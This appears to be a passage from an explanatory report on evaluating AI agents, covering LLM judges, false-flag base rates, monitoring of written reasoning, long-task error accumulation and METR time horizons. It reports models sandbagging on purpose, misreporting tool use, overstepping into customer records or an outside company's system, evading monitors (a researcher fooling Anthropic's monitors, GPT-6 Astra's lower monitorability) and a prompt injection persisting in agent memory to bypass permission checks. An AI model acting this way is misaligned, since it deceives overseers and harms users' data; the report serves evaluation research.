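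Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to runs by 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They used judge models to look for correct runs that the grader had failed, then checked the findings by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Removing these raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The share would have roughly doubled whether or not the removed tasks were faulty, because they made up half the total and agents had almost never passed them. The claim that the benchmark hid real ability therefore depends on the manual check.

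Their other result comes from 13 of the remaining tasks, in which a simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly equal scores on the benchmark.

### Judging steps and judging the whole run

A judge can give one verdict on a run or assess it step by step. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions about how an agent should carry out a research task. In one task, the agent had to find how many points the drivers over 28 had scored in a particular Formula 1 race. The questions included whether the agent had looked up the race calendar and whether it had used a program to add up the points.

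GPT-4.1 gave the right answer and scored 84 out of 100 for following the procedure. It lost marks because it added up the points without running a program. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but gave a wrong answer after reasoning incorrectly about which drivers qualified. The older o3-mini scored 25. It skipped the calendar, named the wrong race, and wrote as though it had run a calculation in a tool it never called. A reviewer can catch this last fault only by comparing the agent's claims with its tool calls.

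Checklists can penalise harmless departures from the expected route, and Gritta and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether the sum required a program. But when a task has a mandatory procedure, such as checking a patient's allergies before prescribing, departing from it is itself a failure. The judges agreed with human labels on 94 to 99 per cent of the checklist questions, though the study covered only 20 tasks.

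Judges are most reliable when a step is directly observable. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, the judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped as required. It was wrong in 13 to 16 per cent of cases when it had to assess meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) asked more of its judge, which had to label what each step was for, such as planning or retrieving information. The study compared the labels with those of one human annotator on 56 steps, using Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

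κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values were 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.11 for grounding. With labels this unreliable, a finding that one model "plans" more than another could just reflect how the judge tends to assign labels.

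Many steps also make sense only in light of earlier ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which assesses agents that operate a computer, has its judge decide which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is still achievable, and whether the step makes progress. On the disk server, the command that deletes "exports_old" looks the same whether or not the agent had opened a file of invoices ten steps earlier. A judge can find the deletion by examining individual steps, but it needs the whole run to decide whether the deletion was overreach.

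### The joint exercise on leakage and fraud

The joint exercise of 2025 tested judge models on this kind of decision. Its strand on data leakage and fraud used about 1,500 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, with 156 tasks per language. The agents were Model A, which was larger and closed, and Model B, which was smaller and openly available.

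The tasks presented three situations, each with its own rule for passing:

- In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent had to ignore or reject the injection without refusing the user's own request.
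- In 25, the request was harmless but vague or risky, such as sending information to a person when several contacts had the same name. The agent could complete the task safely or ask for clarification.

Model A passed 46 per cent of tasks on average across the languages, and Model B passed 23 per cent. The highest pass rates in an earlier exercise with chatbots were around 99 per cent, although Seah and colleagues caution that the models and topics differed. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for every model or situation.

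Pass rates did not always reflect whether an agent's intentions were safe. About 30 per cent of the harmless English tasks failed in execution. In Farsi, agents that began a harmful task often completed only part of it because they could not operate the tools. The Canadian team that tested Farsi expects the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Each model also attempted each task only once.

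Two further models judged the runs: Model C, which was large and closed, and Model D, which was smaller and open and officially supported only English. Speakers of each language labelled the same runs, with the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet so as not to influence them. The discrepancy rate was the share of the runs people were able to label on which the judge disagreed with them about pass or fail. It averaged about 23 per cent for Model C, ranging from 15 to 36 per cent by language, and about 28 per cent for Model D, ranging from 23 to 41 per cent. It was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

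Some disagreements arose because the judges misread the task. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, the judges classed the request as harmless. Other disagreements concerned partial compliance. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. Judges also contradicted themselves, as when one noted that the agent had started the task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

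In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. The direction of the error also varied with the situation. The Japanese team compared one judge's verdicts with its own labels, and its percentages for one agent on the English tasks correspond to these counts:

| Situation | Runs | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
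| Harmless request with injection | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless but vague or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge and the people both passed 56 per cent of runs overall, but they disagreed on at least 30 runs. The judge was too lenient towards agents with harmful users and too strict towards agents that faced an injection. A tester who compared only the overall rates would have found no errors.

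The human labels were also inconsistent. Annotators disagreed about whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name was harmful. Some gave nearly every run a pass or fail, while others often marked runs as impossible to assess. This may explain why the Mandarin results don't fit the overall ones. The Australian team reports discrepancies for Model D of 45 per cent on fraud and 65 per cent on leakage, whose average cannot fall within the model's overall range. The team attributes part of its leakage figure to runs that annotators had marked as impossible to assess, which the main calculation excludes.

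Some of the judges' errors look avoidable. The original prompt asked the judge to work out which of the three situations it was looking at, although the testers already knew. The French team wrote and tried a version without this step as a proof of concept. Seah and colleagues conclude that judges can indicate a direction but cannot yet reliably replace people. That conclusion applies to two models from 2025, one of which worked mostly in languages it did not officially support.

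### How often judges and people agree

Several newer studies report much better agreement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents follow a user's personal preferences, the judge and human annotators agreed on 97.0 per cent of tasks in a sample of 100 runs. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the judge was right in 98 per cent of 50 cases about whether an agent had carried out a favour, and in 92 per cent about whether the favour was volunteered. These judges applied detailed criteria to fairly concrete events.

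Agreement was lower when the judge had to decide whether agents had made something up. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), people reviewed 224 runs of industrial tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had to distinguish invented information from ordinary failure, and identify its type and where it occurred. Agreement was 64.9 per cent in one group of reviewers and 59.7 per cent in the other.

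Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents, with two to four students labelling each run. On average, two students agreed 88.4 per cent of the time, although they only had to decide whether the agent had succeeded. They settled disagreements by discussion. An LLM judge that agrees with a single reviewer 88 per cent of the time on such a task may be doing as well as a second reviewer would. People probably agree less often on whether an administrator would have approved of a deletion, because that is harder to judge.

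Some validations cannot show how much of the disagreement between a judge and human labels comes from the annotators disagreeing among themselves. The two annotators for *iPrefBench* labelled separate halves of the sample, so nobody could compare their labels. *MM-ToolSandBox* had three experts each label the same 100 runs and gave them the same information as the judge, so no disagreement could come from seeing different evidence.

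Adding a second judge model is cheaper than adding people, but the two models may miss the same problems. Dubois and colleagues warn that judge models can favour long answers and answers written by themselves or similar models. They also advise testers to revalidate the whole scanner whenever they change the judge model, since another model may apply the same rubric differently.

A high agreement rate is also weak evidence that a judge can detect rare behaviour. If one run in 100 contains an unintended action, a judge that never flags anything will agree with a perfect human reviewer 99 per cent of the time. In the phone-agent study, 47 per cent of runs failed, so a judge's accuracy on those runs does not predict how well it would find one bad run among 100.

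### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer runs the disk agent 10,000 times, and the agent deletes something it should not have in 1 per cent of runs. A judge model detects 80 per cent of these cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good runs.

The judge flags 80 of the 100 bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones (5 per cent). Only 80 of these 575 flags are right, or about 14 per cent. A developer who reported the share of runs flagged, 5.75 per cent, as the rate of unintended deletions would overstate the true rate of 1 per cent almost sixfold.

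This happens because good runs far outnumber bad ones, so even a small error rate on good runs produces more flags than the bad runs do. Something similar happened in UK AISI's sabotage tests, where human reviewers dismissed all the flags for unprompted sabotage.

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can work back to the true rate. Let p be the true rate, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and q the share of runs flagged. Flags come from bad runs that the judge detects and good runs that it misjudges:

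q = p·d + (1 − p)·f.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (d − f).

In the example, p = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1 per cent, as it should be. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The correction works well only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. Here is what it would calculate from the same 575 flags under slightly different assumptions:

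| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 4.5% | 1.7% |
| 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 6.0% | −0.3% |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. The estimate is far less sensitive to the assumed detection rate. Assuming 70 or 90 per cent instead of 80 changes it to 1.2 or 0.9 per cent.

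Few validation studies are large enough to give such a precise figure. If reviewers checked 400 good runs and the judge had flagged 20 of them, they would estimate the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, but the real rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 7 per cent. The corrected rate of unintended deletions could then be between zero and about 3.6 per cent. To know the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, they would need to check about 7,300 good runs. The false-alarm rate may also change when the agent changes, because a new model may write in a way that triggers more false alarms.

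For rare behaviour it is usually better to have people read all the flagged runs. If reviewers judged all 575 correctly, they would find the 80 real cases and show that the rate was at least 0.8 per cent. The other 20 cases would be among the 9,425 unflagged runs, about one in every 470, so a small random sample of those runs would probably contain none. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly confirmed one in 20 of the false flags, they would add about 25 cases that never happened.

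Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a transcript for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that even an imperfect judge provides information that outcome scores cannot. This is their reply to the objection that a model used to check another model needs checking too. It is a good defence of using judges to find incidents, but a weaker defence of using them to estimate a rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a judge can be much better at its task than the agent was at its own and still produce mostly false flags.

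### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Whether an agent has overreached or caused a side effect depends on what it knew, and its written reasoning is often the most direct evidence of that. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer questions wrongly because doing too well would be penalised. In another case, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell that run from one in which o3 never considered underperforming.

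METR gave considerable weight to models' written reasoning in its risk report on four AI companies. It found that the companies' most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which made monitoring that reasoning likely to work. METR based this partly on the models' architecture, which it said prevented them from doing long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR believes monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This comparison assumes a model's reasoning would be as frank as a person's private notes.

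But a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what led to an action. It can describe things that never happened, like o3-mini's calculation. In the joint exercise's cyber strand, an agent claimed that a program had revealed hidden text, although the program was not installed. Reviewers can expose such claims by checking the tool calls, but they have no comparable check for a motive that the model left out.

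Reasoning can also conflict with behaviour. The Korean team in the joint exercise found agents that warned against a harmful task and then carried it out, and others that used a harmful tool and then refused in their final message. A judge that gave too much weight to the words could class both as refusals. An agent that considers a forbidden shortcut and rejects it may also trigger a false alarm. Reasoning is therefore strongest as evidence when an agent states an intention and then acts on it. If an agent states no intention, that is weak evidence that it had none.

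In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this kind of evidence had become less useful for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the company found a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning, meaning that the reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves than earlier models' reasoning did. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes system card passages saying that OpenAI tested monitorability both under ordinary conditions and under conditions that encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

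*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade them. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the finding about evasion, which concerns how visible misbehaviour is in the model's reasoning rather than how often it occurs.

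Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a further concern about GPT-6 Astra's use of looped transformers, a design in which a model can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about GPT-6 Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. METR's finding about architecture came before GPT-6 Astra's release, so it may not hold for models built this way.

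A loss of monitorability can make a model look safer than its predecessor even when its behaviour has not changed. Suppose the judge in the disk example relies on the agent's reasoning, and detects 80 per cent of the old model's unintended deletions but only 50 per cent of the new model's. Both models make unintended deletions in 1 per cent of runs, but the judge flags 5.75 per cent of the old model's runs and 5.45 per cent of the new model's. A developer who still assumed 80 per cent detection would calculate a true rate of 0.6 per cent for the new model and report that unintended deletions had fallen by two fifths. Tests that count actions directly, such as OpenAI's count of attacks on its planted honeypots, do not have this problem.

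## Tasks that last hours or days

The disk-clearing run took the agent only a few steps. Other agents work for hours or days and take thousands of steps, as some did in Irregular's security tests. A long task can go wrong even if every step is easy, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. The results of early steps also stay on the machine and in the text the model reads later, where they can affect later steps. Tests made of short tasks do not show these problems, however difficult the tasks are.

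### How small error rates add up

Suppose that an agent takes an unintended action on one step in 10,000, and that each step is independent of the others. If r is the rate per step, the chance that a run of n steps contains at least one unintended action is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

For a run of 5,000 steps this gives 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The same agent looks very different in short and long runs:

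| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one unintended action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 20,000 | 86% |

To cut the chance for a 5,000-step run to 1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the rate to about one step in 500,000.

The same reasoning shows how long a task an agent can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps H that an agent can complete without an error at a chosen success rate s, when it gets each step right with probability p:

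H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent, an improvement that would look trivial on a short test, gives it the same chance of completing a 693-step task, which is ten times as long.

Both formulas assume that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and real agents can do better or worse than they imply. An agent that notices a failed command can try another, so an error doesn't always ruin the task. Self-correction helps less with unintended actions, because some can't be undone, such as emailing the company's invoices to a stranger.

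One error can also lead to more. If the disk agent wrongly concludes early on that everything on the server has a backup, it may delete several folders for the same reason. The average rate per step then no longer determines how many runs go wrong. At one unintended action in 10,000 steps, a 5,000-step run contains half an unintended action on average. If these actions always came in groups of ten, the average would be the same, but only about 5 per cent of runs would contain any. Fewer users would be affected, but each would have much more damage to repair.

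### An experiment with running totals

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot plan them or because they make mistakes carrying them out, so they gave the models a task that needed no planning. Each model received a list of five-letter English words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

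The researchers tested seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the numerical values set during training. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

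Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one they had written, and varied how many of those answers were wrong. Even with an entirely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has been going, so earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Using a larger model did not solve this.

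Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better, and their own earlier mistakes did not affect them. When the researchers asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models are from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

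The experiment measured errors in addition rather than conduct, so it does not show that an agent that exceeds its permissions once becomes more likely to do so again. UK AISI's sabotage tests address that question more directly, because three of the four models sometimes continued sabotage that the record attributed to them.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because one agent may use a single command where another uses twenty. METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection, most of which concern software. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve from the educational-testing model, to the agent's successes and failures:

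P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the agent succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80 per cent. It is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, h, and is about a fifth as long if β is 0.6, for example.

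An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. This does not mean that the agent worked for 12 hours, or that it can be trusted with half a day's work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50 per cent success does not address reliability at all. A rough calculation supports him. With a β of 0.6, the same agent would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. That figure extrapolates the curve far beyond the point where METR reports it, so it is an illustration of how large the difference is, not a measurement.

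### Why the estimates became unstable

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the 12 hours literally, although she works at METR. She gives these reasons:

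- The collection has many fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones.
- METR has more often had to guess the human times for the long tasks.
- The best models now solve nearly everything in the collection.

Having only a small number of long tasks makes estimates of an agent's horizon imprecise. As a rough calculation, if an agent attempts 31 tasks, all close to its horizon, and passes half, the pass rate is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. With a β of 0.6, the horizon is then uncertain by a factor of about 2.3, so if the estimate is 12 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. If the agent passes almost every task, the upper limit is even less certain, because there are too few failures to show how long tasks must be before its pass rate falls.

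Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, but that the data cannot show whether progress had sped up. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Adding long tasks is expensive, partly because people have to do them too. At $150 an hour, paying three experts to attempt each of the 31 longest tasks would cost at least $112,000. Agent runs also cost more as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a separate study in which METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but closer checking showed that their gains were random noise. At that price, 100 runs could cost $1 million,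 so testers may have to tell progress from chance using only a few runs.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its graph. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time of the earlier graph as four months, whereas METR's first estimate, in 2025, was seven months. The estimate depends on which models and years the trend covers.

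The update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success. This is easier in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

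This matters for conduct because many decisions in a long task, such as whether to delete "exports_old" or wait for the administrator, have no automatic check. A rising time horizon on tasks that a program can score is therefore weak evidence that agents are getting better at such decisions. Results on two kinds of judgment task don't show that agents are getting worse at them either.

### What the tasks leave out

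Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects to METR's human sample, which he calls exceedingly small and biased towards the researchers' peers. If the people who set the times are unusually fast or slow, every horizon shifts with them. His other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and here he can quote METR's own list of differences from real work:

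- A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.
- The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish mistakes.

The last difference matters most for unintended actions. In a forgiving environment, an agent can try something, see it fail and try something else, and still get the same final score as if it had been careful throughout. On the administrator's server, such a failed first attempt might have destroyed the invoices.

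Data from real work partly supports Witkin. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates imply horizons well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for a model released in February. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

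In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. He adds that at 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predict. But success on long tasks did rise steeply inside OpenAI, so the upward trend on METR's benchmark seems to be real. Witkin's "almost nothing" is too strong about the trend, though his doubts about the level look justified. The comparison is loose because OpenAI and METR used different tasks and different criteria for success.

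### What a completed long task can hide

A time horizon does not describe what an agent did on the way to the result. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test called APEX-Harm, in which agents often delivered correct work but also took an unauthorised action. When a run is long, such harm can be hard to find even with the full transcript.

An agent can go beyond its task without any single step looking wrong. An agent checking disk space for an administrator might read a configuration file to find out which program writes the logs, then open that program's database to see how much space it uses, then read the customer records inside. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, but the administrator never asked it to read customer records. He, Wang and Zhang (2026) called this drift in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* and tested whether monitors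 could detect it from individual steps. They used runs in which an agent pursued an attacker's aim, such as copying out data or deleting logs, with ordinary system tools. Nine measures of each step, including how uncertain the model was about its words, detected drift poorly with all three models used to calculate them.

The researchers scored the measures by AUC, the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the best of the 27 combinations reached 73.5 per cent. They then had a model score each complete run on whether the agent stayed within its role, whether it was still pursuing the user's goal, and whether it had evidence for what it did. The AUC rose to between 97 and 99 per cent.

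Some of that improvement probably comes from asking better questions. The three questions refer directly to the user's task, whereas the measure of the model's uncertainty was never designed to show whether an action was authorised. The researchers also constructed the drift themselves. But context is still necessary, because the command that opens the customer records would be correct if the administrator had asked for it.

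When an agent fails to do something it should have done, it leaves even less evidence. The scaffold may cause such a failure, because it condenses earlier parts of a long session to make room for new text. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this process kept only 17 per cent of the user's constraints on average. If the administrator had begun with "ask me before deleting anything that people might need", the agent could lose that instruction halfway through and never ask. Extracting the constraints at the start and storing them separately preserved most of them. A short test would miss the problem because the scaffold would not need to condense anything.

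Other effects appear only after the test has ended. The disk agent might set up a nightly job that deletes any folder with "old" in its name. A grader who checked the server that afternoon would find every file still there. In an experiment Shah and Kathrotia describe, a web agent read a manipulated product page and saved the hidden instructions in its long-term memory. It later recalled them on other websites, where the instructions bypassed permission checks. A tester who examined only the visit to the product page would have seen no harm.

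To catch delayed effects, testers can search for what the agent has left behind, including scheduled jobs, new accounts and stored memories. They can also keep the environment running after the agent stops, or set the environment's clock forward. They have to guess how long to wait, because a problem such as a missing log may not matter to anyone until the company's accounts are due.

### Checkpoints, partial credit and the step that went wrong

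Shao and colleagues used checkpoints to measure how far agents had got, but checkpoints can also show when something went wrong. If the tester saves a copy of the server every 100 steps, a 5,000-step run produces 50 copies. When "exports_old" is missing at the end, she looks for it in the middle copy, then in the middle of whichever half must contain the deletion, and so on. This narrows the search to 100 steps after at most six checks. The method works only for changes that last. If the agent copied the invoices elsewhere and then removed the copy between two checkpoints, none of the saved copies of the server would show it.

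A partial-credit rubric awards points for the parts of a task that the agent completed, which gives more information than a single pass or fail at the end of two days. For the disk task, a tester might award 20 points for finding the largest folders, 30 for clearing the cache and old logs, 30 for asking about "exports_old" and 20 for an accurate closing report. An agent that deleted the invoices without asking could score 70, while an agent that asked first but wrote an inaccurate report would score 80. The ten-point difference hardly reflects the loss of the invoices, so testers should record serious harm separately instead of letting points for other work offset it.

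Failure attribution means finding the step that caused a failure, which may come long before the damage. If the scaffold dropped the administrator's instruction at step 2,000 and the agent deleted the folder at step 4,000, changing the model might not help. Automated methods have been poor at this. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the first three methods tried on Who&When, a collection of failures by groups of agents, found the responsible step in 14.2 per cent of cases.

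They blame the records as well as the methods. Ordinary transcripts list the model's messages and tool calls but often omit what happens to information between them. Other researchers replayed existing agent records through a monitor and found that the records rarely included approvals and never included times. A reviewer could see a deletion but could not tell whether the administrator had permitted it an hour earlier.

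Shah and Kathrotia propose that the scaffold write an entry each time information moves, for example from a web page into the model's text, or from that text into long-term memory. Each entry records where the material came from, what was kept if it was condensed, and which approvals were in force. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that later tampering can be detected. In 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults, these records made it possible to trace causes and find violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. However, the records were designed to catch these kinds of faults, and they cannot capture what an agent does through an unlogged channel.

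Even after a tester restores a saved copy, text from the abandoned part of a run may still influence the agent. The model's server stores the results of its calculations on earlier text to avoid repeating them. In experiments on seven families of open models, researchers removed the text from an abandoned part of a run but kept these stored results. In 25 of 63 cases, the stored results changed a decision that the removed text should no longer have influenced. Rebuilding them fixed every case. A tester who returns to a checkpoint to try a different path should therefore restore the model's server as well as the agent's files.

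### Auditing the whole run

The most direct way to deal with drift is to keep comparing the run with the original task. The monitor built by He and colleagues starts by listing what the task requires and what evidence would show that each item is finished. After every step, a language model describes what the agent did and why it might be relevant. Fixed rules then update the scores for role, goal and evidence, so a reviewer can trace why an alarm went off. Because small deviations add up, the monitor can intervene before any one of them becomes serious.

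The researchers tested it on computer use, financial documents and hospital records. With the two larger models they tried, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was above 93 per cent in all three areas. It had more trouble with agents that appeared to check their work but left a requirement unmet, or that carried on after the task was complete. Its ability to catch these depended on whether an outside observer could see that the task was finished. An observer can easily see when the disk target has been met, but "make sure nothing important is lost" has no visible end point.

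### What it costs to read the runs

A tester who does not want to rely on a monitor can read the transcripts. Here is an estimate for 100 runs, with assumptions that she could replace with her own:

- Each run lasts 48 hours and contains 5,000 steps, or one about every 35 seconds.
- Each step adds 300 words of reasoning, commands and results.
- A reviewer reads 250 words a minute and works 1,600 hours a year.

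One run then contains 1.5 million words and takes 100 hours to read. Reading all 100 runs takes 10,000 hours, or more than six years of one person's work. At $150 an hour, that costs $1.5 million, compared with $1 million for the runs themselves at $10,000 each. The tester would need a second reader to measure disagreement, which would double the reading cost.

Cheaper methods find less. If the agent takes an unintended action on one step in 10,000, the 100 runs contain about 50 such actions. Suppose also that a judge model can flag 1 per cent of the steps and that the flags include 80 per cent of the unintended actions, and that a person needs five minutes to check each flag in context:

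| Method | Steps a person reads | Hours | Unintended actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every run closely | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Skim every run at 10 seconds a step | 500,000 | 1,390 | 50, many of them easy to miss |
| Read ten random runs closely | 50,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Check only the flagged steps | 5,000 | 420 | 40 |

Checking the flags is by far the most efficient way to find incidents, even though only 40 of the 5,000 flags would be real. But the 80 per cent figure is an assumption that checking flags cannot test, and it is probably too high for drift and omitted duties, which may not show in any single step. Reading ten random runs in full gives the tester some chance of finding incidents the judge misses. Doing both would take about 1,400 hours, most of a year for one reviewer.

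## Estimating rare failures from repeated runs

A single run shows what an agent did once, which may not be what it usually does. In one of the misconfigured Irregular tests, an internal Anthropic model broke into an outside company's system, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic at first listed this among its reasons for "cautious optimism", although it warned against reading much into isolated incidents. When Anthropic later restarted the model repeatedly from the point where it had stopped, the model backed away again only about 5.5 per cent of the time, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck.

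### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent with a 90 per cent success rate has an almost exactly 100 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but only a 43 per cent chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because a company needs its agent to treat every customer correctly.

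Pass@k suits a programmer who checks several attempts and keeps the best one, while pass^k suits an agent that works unattended. For harmful actions, the relevant figure is usually the chance of at least one. If the disk agent runs every night and deletes something important in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of at least one important deletion within a year is 97 per cent. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once also grows with repeated attempts.

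An average success rate does not determine pass^k when an agent's success rate varies between tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 per cent of runs on a ten-task test. One always completes nine tasks and never completes the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90 per cent. The other succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is 43 per cent. A user could learn not to give the first agent the task it fails, but the second agent might fail on any task.

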